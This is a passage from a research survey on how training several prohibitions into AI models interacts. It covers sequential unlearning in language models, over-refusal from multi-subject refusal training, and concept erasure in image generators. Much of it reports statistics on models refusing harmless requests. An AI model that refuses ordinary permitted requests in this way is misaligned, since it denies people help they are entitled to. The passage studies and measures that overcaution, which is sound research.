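| Method | Llama-3-8B: 60 | 180 | 300 | Qwen3-14B: 60 | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| NPO + KL term | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
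| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

FIT is the researchers' own method. On Llama-3-8B, its utility fell by 0.12 over the first 60 requests and by 0.17 over the next 60, then stayed near 0.71 for the remaining 180. If interference had grown with every request, utility would have fallen slowly at first and faster later. FIT's final forgetting score was 0.73, so it also removed the records less exactly than retraining would have. After FIT, the model scored 65.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 66.0 percent for the model trained only on retained records. After gradient ascent it scored 24.4 percent, about what guessing would give.

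One row shows the opposite trend. Gradient ascent with retain training ruined Llama-3-8B within 60 requests, but by 300 requests the model had regained almost half its utility. Presumably each request brought another round of training on the retained records, which gradually repaired the damage. With such a method, more requests also bring more repair, so the model's utility is a poor guide to how much the requests interfere with one another.

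The scores at intermediate stages are approximate because Xu and colleagues interpolated between two comparison models instead of training one for every stage. The set of retained records also shrinks from 540 after 60 requests to 300 at the end, so each stage tests slightly different content.

### Redundancy, instability and drift

Xu and colleagues attribute collapse in long sequences to three causes, and FIT has one component for each.

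If a hundred people ask a company to delete their profiles, every request contains words like "address" and "occupation", and each removal lowers the probability of those words a little further. Eventually the model may lose common words that it needs everywhere. FIT therefore skips chunks of a new request that are similar to earlier requests, unless leaving a chunk out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. This exception is meant to catch cases like "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but contain different private facts. The researchers' plot of shared words falling to zero probability is an estimate from a model of the process, not a measurement.

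Repeating the same objective can push the weights in the same direction each time, which makes the steps unstable. FIT varies the objective according to how strongly the loss on a request responds to small changes in the embeddings of its words. It uses an aggressive objective, such as training on random labels, when the response is weak, and NPO with a KL term when it is strong. This measure provably bounds how much the loss can change when the embeddings change slightly. Unlearning changes the weights rather than the embeddings, so the proof only loosely supports using the measure to choose an objective.

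The third cause is parameter drift, in which the weights gradually move away from their original values. To limit it, FIT switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and trains only the quarter of the layers that affect the loss most.

The researchers then removed one component at a time. The table shows retained utility on Llama-3-8B and, in the last column, the percentage of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) that the model solved after 300 requests.

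| Version | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 57.0 |
| Without filtering | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 55.7 |
| Without choice of objective | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 14.1 |
| Without choice of layers | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 55.0 |

Only the version without a choice of objective deteriorates disproportionately as requests accumulate. It is almost as good as full FIT after 60 requests and nearly useless after 180. Instability is therefore the best candidate for a cause of interference. Training all the layers does more harm at first, lowering utility by 0.29 within 60 requests, but the gap to full FIT does not widen after that. Leaving out the filter lowers utility by about 0.1 throughout. In this test, drift and redundancy seem to do a fixed amount of harm rather than harm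 that builds up with each request.

The comparison shows that each component helps, but it doesn't establish that each proposed cause is real. For example, the filter reduces the amount of text the model trains on, and less training would probably do less harm even if none of the deleted chunks were redundant. PCH may also contain too little repetition to show the full effect of redundancy.

### Order, and when the model learned the facts

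If partial forgetting causes the damage, similar removal requests should do more harm when they are consecutive than when they are spread apart. Wuerkaixi and colleagues came close to testing this by alternating between BBC news and Harry Potter books over seven removals. Removing a book after news lowered the model's general ability only slightly, and by less than removing one book after another did in a books-only sequence. But when the third removal returned to news, models trained with the existing methods lost a lot of general ability. An unrelated request in between seems to delay the harm but not prevent it.

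A full test of order would also have to make the same seven removals in a different order, with all the news first and then all the books, and compare the final models. Xu and colleagues used a fixed stream of requests, so their 300-request runs don't show whether the same records in another order would have led to a better or worse result.

The order of earlier training could matter too. TOFU, PCH and the news part of MUSE all add the target facts in a final round of training just before unlearning. A commercial model might instead have been trained on a fact thousands of times over months, and have learned much else since. Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest that their Llama 2 model had learned the news articles only shallowly, which made it easy to push the removal too far. That is plausible, but they didn't vary how early or how thoroughly the model had learned the articles.

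Yuan and colleagues did test facts that a model already knew. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one joint run to remove its knowledge of only 20 real people, then gave it general tests. With NPO and retain training, its score on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 51.1 percent to zero, while its mathematics score fell only from 75.5 to 69.3. An average over many subjects would have hidden most of this failure. The researchers suspect that trivia suffered because its short questions and answers resemble those in the forget set. With maximum entropy, the trivia score was still 48.5 percent.

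### Newer methods and larger tasks

Recent methods have improved the removal of a single batch. Lu and colleagues measure forgetting with a small classifier rather than by the likelihood of the forgotten text. The classifier predicts whose data influenced each answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the forgotten source. Gibberish earns less reward than a sensible answer that resembles someone else's data. After 20 TOFU authors were removed at once from Llama 2, the model's overlap with the correct answers was 0.41 for forgotten authors and 0.80 for retained ones. A retrained model scored 0.38 and 0.92. NPO scored 0.29 and 0.32, so it had damaged both groups almost equally. On the newer Qwen3-8B, Lu and colleagues' method scored 0.47 and 0.72, against 0.38 and 0.83 for retraining. Success with one batch of 20 may not carry over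 to ten batches of two, as NPO's collapse showed.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues leave models of 70 billion and above to later work. Gradient ascent took longer to ruin Qwen3-14B than Llama-3-8B, which might mean that larger models can tolerate more removals. But the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides size, and both scored zero by the end.

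The requests are also narrow. The 300 targets in PCH are short texts of three kinds, all from the same generator. A company might have to remove from one model a novelist's books, a private address and a method for making a toxin. The alternating runs suggest that unrelated subjects may interfere with one another less than similar ones. But each subject has its own permitted neighbours, so a retain set for 300 unrelated subjects would need to cover far more than the 300 records left over in PCH.

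## Over-refusal when refusal training covers many subjects

Commercial chatbots refuse requests on subjects as different as malware, hate speech and self-harm, so refusal training is a natural place to look for interference between unrelated prohibitions. This interference would appear as over-refusal. A model trained to refuse requests on twenty subjects might refuse more harmless requests than we would expect from the effects of training on each subject separately.

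### Three kinds of training signal

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful prompts with suitable refusals and mix them into a set of ordinary instructions. A small share of these pairs is often enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mix with about 5 percent refusals can produce safe answers to about 95 percent of harmful prompts.

Preference training adds a bad answer for contrast. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ (here a refusal) and a rejected answer y⁻ (here a harmful one). Direct preference optimisation, the DPO of the unlearning experiments, minimises the average of

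−log σ(β·[log(p(y⁺|x)/p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x)/p_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where p_ref, σ and β play the same roles as in NPO. The loss falls as the refusal gains on the harmful answer. Harmless prompts play no part in it unless the developer adds pairs in which the refusal is the bad answer.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace most of the human rankings with written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that statement i is true of answer c to prompt p. Reinforcement learning then maximises

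R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ·φᵢ(p, c),

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Mu and colleagues choose the weights wᵢ so that, as far as possible, a better answer outscores a worse one by at least one point. Harmless prompts have their own rules, which penalise refusals.

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" describes a model trained with rule-based rewards on four subjects: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Human evaluators found that the model refused 3.0 percent of harmless prompts and that 2.7 percent of its answers were unsafe. A model trained on human rankings for the same four subjects gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3 percent of harmless prompts. Over-refusal can therefore differ fivefold between models with the same list of prohibited subjects.

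### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Researchers also use OR-Bench, which is much larger than XSTest. It has 80,000 harmless but alarming prompts written by language models, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that models often refuse. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran one set of models on several such tests. On average, the models refused 12.1 percent of XSTest prompts, 6.2 percent of OR-Bench prompts and 40.5 percent of prompts in the researchers' own collection, which includes only prompts that at least one model had refused.

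Scores from different tests are therefore not comparable. OpenAI's model trained on human rankings refused 15.6 percent of the harmless prompts in the company's automated test, but 4.5 percent of the XSTest prompts it was given. Scores also depend on how a study counts refusals. Some studies search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches answers that apologise and then help, while others ask a second language model to judge.

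An overall score also averages over subjects, so a model that refuses every harmless question about drugs can score the same as one that refuses a few harmless questions on every subject. The two problems probably have different causes.

### One gate or many

The shared-gate hypothesis is that a model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse requests on every subject. Suppose the model gives each request a single danger score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Training the model to refuse a new subject could lower the threshold for all requests, so a ban on malware might make the model more reluctant to discuss kitchen knives. If each subject had its own mechanism, the only harmless requests affected by the ban would be those that resemble requests for malware, much as overlap predicts for image generators.

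A shared gate could cause severe interference. Suppose the danger scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, the refusal threshold starts three standard deviations above the average, and each new subject lowers it by half a standard deviation. The model initially refuses 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and one new subject raises this to 0.6 percent. If each subject's effect were independent, four subjects would add about 2 percentage points. With a shared gate, four subjects lower the threshold to one standard deviation above the average, and the model refuses 16 percent of harmless requests.

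But a shared gate could also mean that training several prohibitions together causes less over-refusal than the sum of what each would cause alone. If training on malware already lowers the threshold enough for the model to refuse requests about weapons, training on weapons may barely lower it further. The two subjects together then cause about as much over-refusal as one, so evidence for a shared gate is not enough to establish interference.

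### Refusal inside the model

Researchers have looked for the mechanism that controls refusal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A refusal direction is the average activation on prompts the model should refuse minus the average on harmless prompts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises how the findings have changed. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal of harmful requests. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of such directions, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing.

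*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crimes and of requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety subjects clustered together, apart from those for impossible or unclear requests.

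These differences hardly affected how often the model refused. When Joad and colleagues pushed the activations along any of the directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the pattern was nearly the same for every direction. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. A sparse autoencoder also revealed a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal, and many other features specific to a few kinds. This would fit a model that recognises subjects separately and then refuses through a shared mechanism.

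Three things may limit what the pushing experiment shows. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 overlap considerably, so a strong push along either also moves the model along the other. Both refusal rates were close to their maximum at the strengths reported, which would hide differences between directions. Most of the directions were also computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, which makes them look more alike.

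Training may determine how much of a model's refusal mechanism the subjects share. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes other work in which fine-tuning with a separate refusal token for each category produced separable directions. But all these measurements come from finished models, so they don't show what happens to a refusal gate when a developer adds a subject.

Lu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve a gate. Training a model to refuse prompt x changes its probability of refusing another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the two prompts' outputs respond to changes in the weights. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming wording, and it hardly changed during training. After training, all three models refused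 more than 20 percent of the harmless prompts with alarming wording.

If refusal spreads by similarity, the effects of several subjects can add up on one harmless prompt. A question about killing a Python process resembles requests about both violence and hacking, so the two subjects could together cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. One observation, from a single prompt, fits a shared gate better than spread by similarity. During training, the smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent, although the request resembles nothing forbidden.

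### Political refusals that spread

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, give the clearest evidence that refusals spread between subjects. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. For example, it should explain what the Australian Border Force did under the refugee policy of 2020, but refuse to write a piece condemning the force as malicious. They generated about 40,000 manipulative requests, had the model write refusals, and fine-tuned it only on these requests and refusals.

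After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.8 percent of manipulative political requests, up from 9.5 percent. On three general collections of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent. The model also refused 185 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (74.0 percent), up from 5 (2.0 percent).

López-Ávila and colleagues then tried adding harmless examples. The table gives percentages after twelve passes. "General" examples are answers to harmless requests on many subjects, and "political" examples are answers to harmless requests close to the forbidden ones.

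| Training data | Manipulative political requests refused | Harmless political requests refused | Unsafe answers on other subjects | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | – | 26.3 | 2.0 |
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 63.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| Refusals + general examples written by the model | 76.0 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Refusals + general examples from elsewhere | 79.5 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 13.2 |
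| Same, with political examples added | 82.8 | 4.6 | 18.2 | 13.2 |

The results for refusals alone support a shared gate. Few of the XSTest prompts are about politics, yet the model refused them slightly more often than harmless political requests. If refusal spread mainly between requests on the same subject, the model should have refused the political requests more often. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that looks dangerous.

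When about 5,000 general examples made up 11 to 13 percent of the training data, the model still refused 76 to 80 percent of manipulative political requests, but most of the effect on other subjects disappeared. That included the beneficial part, as unsafe answers rose back to about 20 percent. Refusals were collected somewhat differently across these runs, but the effects are far larger than the differences between repeated runs. How much refusal spreads to other subjects therefore depends heavily on whether the training data include examples of when to answer.

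The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a single refusal threshold for all subjects. They differ only in the 5,000 political examples, which cut refusals of harmless political requests from 53.0 to 4.6 percent and left the XSTest result unchanged. A single threshold should have changed both. The same change to a distilled DeepSeek model lowered refusals of harmless political requests from 82.0 to 28.7 percent, while XSTest refusals rose from 18.0 to 19.2 percent. A model can evidently learn what to refuse within one subject without changing what it refuses in others.

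These results are consistent with a language model having both a general tendency to refuse and more specific boundaries. Training on refusals alone strengthens the general tendency, while general harmless examples weaken it. Harmless examples similar to a forbidden request adjust the boundary around that request.

None of this measures interference, because the experiment has only one prohibited subject. Adding a second subject in the same way would not help much, since the XSTest refusal rate is already too close to 100 percent to show any excess.

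### More safety data, with opposite results

Mu and colleagues varied the amount of safety training while keeping the same four subjects. As they increased the share of safety prompts used in reinforcement learning, safety improved and over-refusal rose slightly. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for a refusal to prompts that call for an answer had a clearer effect, a tradeoff between more safety and less over-refusal. When they raised the share of self-harm prompts about fourfold, the style of the model's responses to those prompts improved and its other safety results did not get worse, so more training on one subject need not make a model more cautious about the rest.

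A mistake in the same project shows how much the balance of examples matters. The first model trained with the human rankings refused every harmless prompt in the test, although safety data made up only 1 percent of the data for its reward model. Only a third of the rankings for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad answer, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they did as bad ones. Mu and colleagues kept the same prohibited subjects but added a refusal as a bad answer to all the rankings for harmless prompts, and the next model no longer refused everything.

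Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, increased the number of unsafe examples much further. They built the Egida dataset from 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics and expanded it with templates that attackers use to disguise such requests. They used DPO to train four models to prefer safe answers and measured over-refusal on OR-Bench by searching for typical refusal phrases.

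Refusal rates stayed fairly stable in three of the models with up to about 6,500 examples, but in Llama-3.1-70B they rose sharply after 2,000 examples and passed 20 percent at close to 4,000. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two models on larger sets that included examples from other collections. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 percent of the main OR-Bench prompts and 70 percent of the hard ones. Qwen-2.5-72B showed no such rise even with 100,000 examples. The number of unsafe examples alone doesn't determine over-refusal, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not explain why the two model families differ.

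More safety data had the opposite effect in AltTrain, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained such models to restate the request, judge whether it is harmful, and then refuse or solve it. The standard training set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The table gives percentages for two distilled DeepSeek models, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

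| Training set | Harmful answers (7B, 8B) | Harmless prompts refused (7B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2, 83.5 | 0.0, 0.4 |
| 500 examples | 7.2, 4.6 | 71.6, 22.0 |
| 1,000 examples (standard) | 14.3, 4.8 | 31.6, 14.0 |
| 3,000 examples | 10.4, 4.7 | 2.4, 2.4 |
| Standard set, but no harmless examples | 2.3, 1.6 | 84.4, 84.8 |
| Standard set, but 10 harmless examples | 5.6, 2.1 | 78.0, 52.0 |
| Standard set, but 50 harmless examples | 11.2, 3.7 | 51.6, 25.2 |
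| Standard set, but 500 harmless examples | 73.4, 73.8 | 2.0, 0.8 |

Training on six times as much data nearly eliminated over-refusal without making the models noticeably less safe. In and colleagues suggest that models learn to judge harm more accurately from a larger set because it contains a wider variety of harmful and harmless requests. If the larger sets kept the standard mix, the number of harmless examples also rose from about 50 to 300, which may explain much of the improvement. But too large a share of harmless examples undid the safety training, as the last row shows.

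The row without harmless examples is also relevant to the shared gate. Those models trained on refusals across many subjects and then refused about 84 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 74 percent after training on political refusals alone. The models and methods differ, and the political experiment used some forty times as many examples. But because training on one subject caused nearly as much over-refusal as training on many, the absence of harmless examples probably matters more than the number of subjects.

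Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise developers not to mix safe data into safety training, because every mix they tried made the models easier to attack. However, they did not measure over-refusal in that comparison, and reducing it is the main benefit of safe data. Their safe data were also general preference examples, not requests chosen to resemble the unsafe ones.

FalseReject is a dataset of 16,000 harmless requests, in 44 categories, designed to look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues had one language model write the requests and another try to tell whether they were really unsafe. The 15,000 requests in the training set come with answers that distinguish safe from unsafe readings. The researchers trained several base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject.

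After training on FalseReject, Llama-3-8B gave at least a partly helpful answer to 64.7 percent of hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 44.6 percent. On FalseReject's own test the share rose from 57.4 to 98.8 percent, but those prompts came from the same process as the training data. Scores on four collections of harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly. The training covered 44 sensitive categories and reduced over-refusal, so broad coverage is not harmful in itself. But the shared-gate hypothesis is about subjects the model must refuse, and most of what this training covered was material it may discuss.

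The form of the refusals mattered at all four sizes Kim and Kim tried, from 256 to 2,048 safety examples. Training on reasons alone had the advantage at each size.

Limited capacity explains these results poorly. If prohibitions caused over-refusal by competing for limited capacity, larger models should have less of it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B fully complied with 78 percent of the harmless requests and Llama-3.1-405B with 56 percent. In the Qwen-2.5 family, compliance had no consistent relation with size. Safety training may differ between models in a family, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't support the capacity explanation.

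### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies measures how over-refusal changes with the number of prohibited subjects when the amount and mix of data stay fixed. Mu and colleagues changed the share of safety prompts within a fixed list of subjects. Egida tested different amounts of data, but the larger sets added examples from other collections, so the mix could change too. AltTrain changed the size of the data set and the number of harmless examples, and FalseReject added harmless examples.

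Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues came closest to testing whether covering more topics increases over-refusal. In a separate experiment, they trained models on one, two, four or six broad topics with controlled amounts of data. Training on more topics sometimes made attacks less successful, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. For these models, they reported only how often attacks succeeded. Testing the same models on OR-Bench would have shown whether training on six topics causes more over-refusal than training on one with the same number of examples.

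As with training steps, if the total number of examples is fixed, each subject gets fewer as subjects are added, so a second series should hold the number per subject constant. Both series would need the same proportion of harmless examples, since a small change in that proportion can move over-refusal by tens of points. López-Ávila and colleagues have also built training data on religion that match their political data, so someone could train on politics, on religion and on both. Including harmless examples would keep the scores far enough below 100 percent to reveal interference.

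### A few firm rules or many written policies

If training on each new subject made a shared refusal mechanism trigger more broadly, developers would have a reason to keep the list of prohibitions short. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, however, argue for detailed policies because a general guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion over what counts as harmful. Vague instructions also make human annotators rely on their own habits. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave people at risk of self-harm an American hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

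Detailed rules are also easier to check and change. The largest grading model judged individual statements about an answer correctly 93.6 percent of the time on average, and researchers could refit the weights on a laptop in a few minutes, far less time than it takes to collect new human rankings. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits behaviour that people can break into clear statements and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality.

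Anthropic takes the opposing view in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic sets a few absolute limits but otherwise prefers judgement to strict rules, partly because rules can fail in unforeseen situations. It also worries that narrow rules will generalise badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional problems, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to put protecting itself first. The political experiment gives this concern some support, because training on one narrow kind of refusal changed the model's behaviour on almost everything that looked dangerous.

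The same experiment shows that narrow training can stay narrow if it includes enough examples of what to answer. A developer can write many policies without adding as many prohibitions, because a policy can also describe what the model should do. All four subjects in Mu and colleagues' policy have a category of permitted requests, such as classifying hateful text or writing a story in which a character dies by suicide. A developer who relies on the model's judgement has fewer boundaries between permitted and prohibited requests to write down, but will find it harder to predict where the model will draw them.

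Good judgement also can't settle limits that depend on who is deploying the model, so someone has to tell the model which ones apply. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share a base model but need different limits on political content.

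## Gaps left in some prohibitions by training others

Prohibitions trained into one model could weaken one another in three ways. The model may suppress each target less well as the list of prohibitions grows (dilution). A later update may restore what an earlier one removed (undoing). Training may also concentrate on some subjects or languages and leave the prohibitions weak in others (uneven coverage).

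### Dilution

Competition for weights or training time could explain some dilution, such as the weaker erasure by Concept Ablation in the UCE artist test, but not dilution in methods that don't change the weights and instead steer each picture during generation.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared training-free erasure methods when two, three and seven concepts were forbidden at once. SAFREE removes the part of a prompt's embeddings that points towards forbidden terms. Their method, EBSG, checks at each denoising step whether the picture is moving towards a forbidden concept. If so, it assigns each patch to a narrower category, such as blood or weapons, and pushes the patch towards a harmless alternative. Each patch gets only the correction that fits it best, so corrections for different concepts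 aren't added together.

A vision-language model judged the pictures. A picture counted as a success if it was relevant to the prompt and either safe or only partly objectionable. SAFREE's average success rate was 65 percent with two concepts, 53 percent with three and 42 percent with seven. EBSG's rates were 77, 82 and 73 percent.

SAFREE's average success falls as the list of prohibited concepts grows because it does badly on the concepts added later, not because of dilution. The list starts with sexual content and violence, then adds shocking images, then self-harm, illegal activity, harassment and hate. Across these three stages, SAFREE's success was 87, 87 and 85 percent on sexual content, and 43, 47 and 48 percent on violence. EBSG's success on violence rose from 63 to 77 to 85 percent.

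A fairer test compares erasing each concept alone with erasing all seven together. Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for separate erasure and the second for joint erasure, averaged over the same seven concepts with 60 prompts for each. Of the four methods, only UCE and RECE edit the weights.

| Method | Success | Full violation | Irrelevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBSG | 73.6 / 73.1 | 12.1 / 7.9 | 14.3 / 19.1 |
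| SAFREE | 54.5 / 41.9 | 41.9 / 28.1 | 3.6 / 30.0 |
| UCE | 33.8 / 35.2 | 49.3 / 37.6 | 16.9 / 27.2 |
| RECE | 37.6 / 29.1 | 30.0 / 15.5 | 32.4 / 55.5 |

With all four methods, joint erasure produced fewer full violations and more irrelevant pictures. SAFREE suppressed harmful content better on average, but its success rate fell because many pictures no longer matched their prompts. Removing the directions of seven concepts from a prompt presumably also removes more of its meaning.

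Two large losses don't show in the average. With SAFREE, full violations rose from 25 to 43 percent for violence and from 17 to 68 percent for shocking images. The rate for violence was already 48 percent with only two concepts on the list, so the loss appeared at the first step and did not grow afterwards. The cause may be SAFREE's separate configuration for erasing several concepts rather than the length of the list.

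### When a later update undoes an earlier one

Suppose a developer trains prohibition A and later prohibition B. Let L_A be the loss for A, which is low when the model suppresses A's target, and let g_A be its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small change Δθ in the weights changes L_A by about g_A·Δθ. Training on B takes the step Δθ = −η·g_B, where η is the learning rate and g_B is the gradient of B's whole objective, including any retain term. Therefore

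change in L_A ≈ −η·(g_A·g_B).

Training on B suppresses A's target further if the inner product of their loss gradients, g_A·g_B, is positive, and undoes part of that suppression if it is negative. For example, with g_A = (1, 0), g_B = (−0.6, 0.8) and a learning rate of η = 0.1, one gradient step on B raises A's loss L_A by about 0.06.

When the inner product is zero, A is safe only to first order, because the formula ignores terms in the square of the step. Those terms matter most if training on A has reached a minimum, because g_A is then zero and any step in a direction where the loss curves upwards raises L_A. Training on "I don't know" answers can reach such a minimum, but gradient ascent cannot.

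Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to keep the inner product at zero without storing the deleted texts. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), works on one linear layer at a time. If the layer maps an input x to W·x, changing W by ΔW changes L_A by the average of δᵀ·ΔW·x over A's texts, where δ is the gradient of L_A with respect to the layer's output. This average is zero if ΔW·x is zero for every input from those texts, whatever δ is.

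After each removal, COP records the main directions of these inputs as the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces each later gradient G with

G·(I − VVᵀ).

COP is a form of null-space editing that protects earlier removals instead of retained concepts. It also projects the retain term, because training on permitted text could bring removed content back.

Belieni and colleagues prove that a removed text's outputs never change, for any step size, if every layer input from that text lies in the recorded directions and every later update avoids those directions. Their experiments only approximate these conditions, because COP keeps at most 256 directions per layer for each request and the optimiser alters the step after the projection. The guarantee also doesn't cover paraphrases of a removed text. Eight requests could use up every direction in most layers of the smaller model they tested, because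 those layers take inputs of 2,048 numbers.

They removed ten TOFU authors from that model, Llama-3.2-1B, two at a time. Each cell in the table gives the results after the first and fifth rounds. Memorisation is the share of answer tokens the model still predicts correctly, averaged over all authors removed so far. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference copy.

| Method | Utility | Memorisation |
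|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.52, 0.16 | 0.71, 0.30 |
| Gradient ascent + COP | 0.53, 0.46 | 0.71, 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.63 |
| NPO + COP | 0.58, 0.53 | 0.57, 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.72, 0.65 |
| SimNPO + COP | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.56, 0.04 | 0.67, 0.49 |
| "I don't know" training + COP | 0.50, 0.47 | 0.73, 0.59 |
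| O³ | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| ALKN | 0.53, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.06 |

COP prevents most of the loss of utility. It was also meant to stop later removals from undoing earlier ones, but the base methods show no sign of this problem, and their memorisation scores fall over the five rounds. Later removals seem to have deepened earlier ones, as a positive inner product would, and the model's general usefulness suffered. However, the scores pool old and new authors, so strong forgetting of the newest pair could hide a partial return of the first.

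The two rival methods for sequences failed in opposite ways. O³ leaves the original weights alone and applies a trained add-on when a detector recognises a forbidden question. It preserved utility but removed little. ALKN ruined the model, although it had done well in its designers' test on Phi-1.5. Belieni and colleagues tried twelve settings for ALKN, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain the failure. A method that works on one model evidently may not work on another.

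A second test removed knowledge of 20 real people from Llama-3.2-3B, four at a time. COP raised final utility from 0.37 to 0.49 with gradient ascent and from 0.62 to 0.72 with SimNPO, but made almost no difference with NPO. This time O³ removed the knowledge but lost most of its utility. All the experiments used five requests and a single random seed, so they provide little evidence about long sequences.

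### Deleted pictures that come back

Undoing is easier to detect when researchers track each target separately. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 300 photographs from a face generator, one after another. They tried to recover each photograph right after its deletion and again after the last deletion. A photograph counted as forgotten if the output's similarity to the original was below 0.7. The table gives the percentage of photographs that counted as forgotten at the first check but not the second, averaged over three training runs.

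| Method | 50 deletions | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASTING | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| SISS | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| FU | 0.7 | 3.3 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| ReTrack | 2.2 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7 | 24.7 | 44.2 | 52.3 |
| EraseDiff | 12.3 | 26.2 | 52.0 | 53.9 |

These results are the clearest evidence that later prohibitions can undo earlier ones. ReTrack preserved image quality in the earlier test with 100 deletions, but here half of its successful deletions had reversed by the end of 300. Some increase in reversals with sequence length is unsurprising, because the first photograph in a longer sequence is followed by more updates. The count also leaves out reversals too mild to cross the threshold. With every method, including LASTING, the average similarity to the deleted photographs was higher at the end than right after each deletion.

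The rates depend heavily on which photographs the researchers delete. With three sets of 200 photographs, EraseDiff's rates were 37, 7 and 41 percent, FU's were 34, 1 and 13 percent, and LASTING's were 2.5, 1 and 1 percent. A comparison using only the second set would have ranked FU level with LASTING.

To predict which deleted photographs would reappear, Kim and colleagues also searched, right after each deletion, for a slightly altered version of the photograph that the model could still denoise easily. Deleted photographs with such a neighbour came back more often. Their method, LASTING, therefore aims each deletion step at the most easily denoised neighbour instead of the photograph itself. Merely deleting a wider region around a photograph is not enough. When the method used a random neighbour, 24 percent of the photographs came back, compared with 2.5 percent for LASTING and 5.5 percent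 for SISS in the same test.

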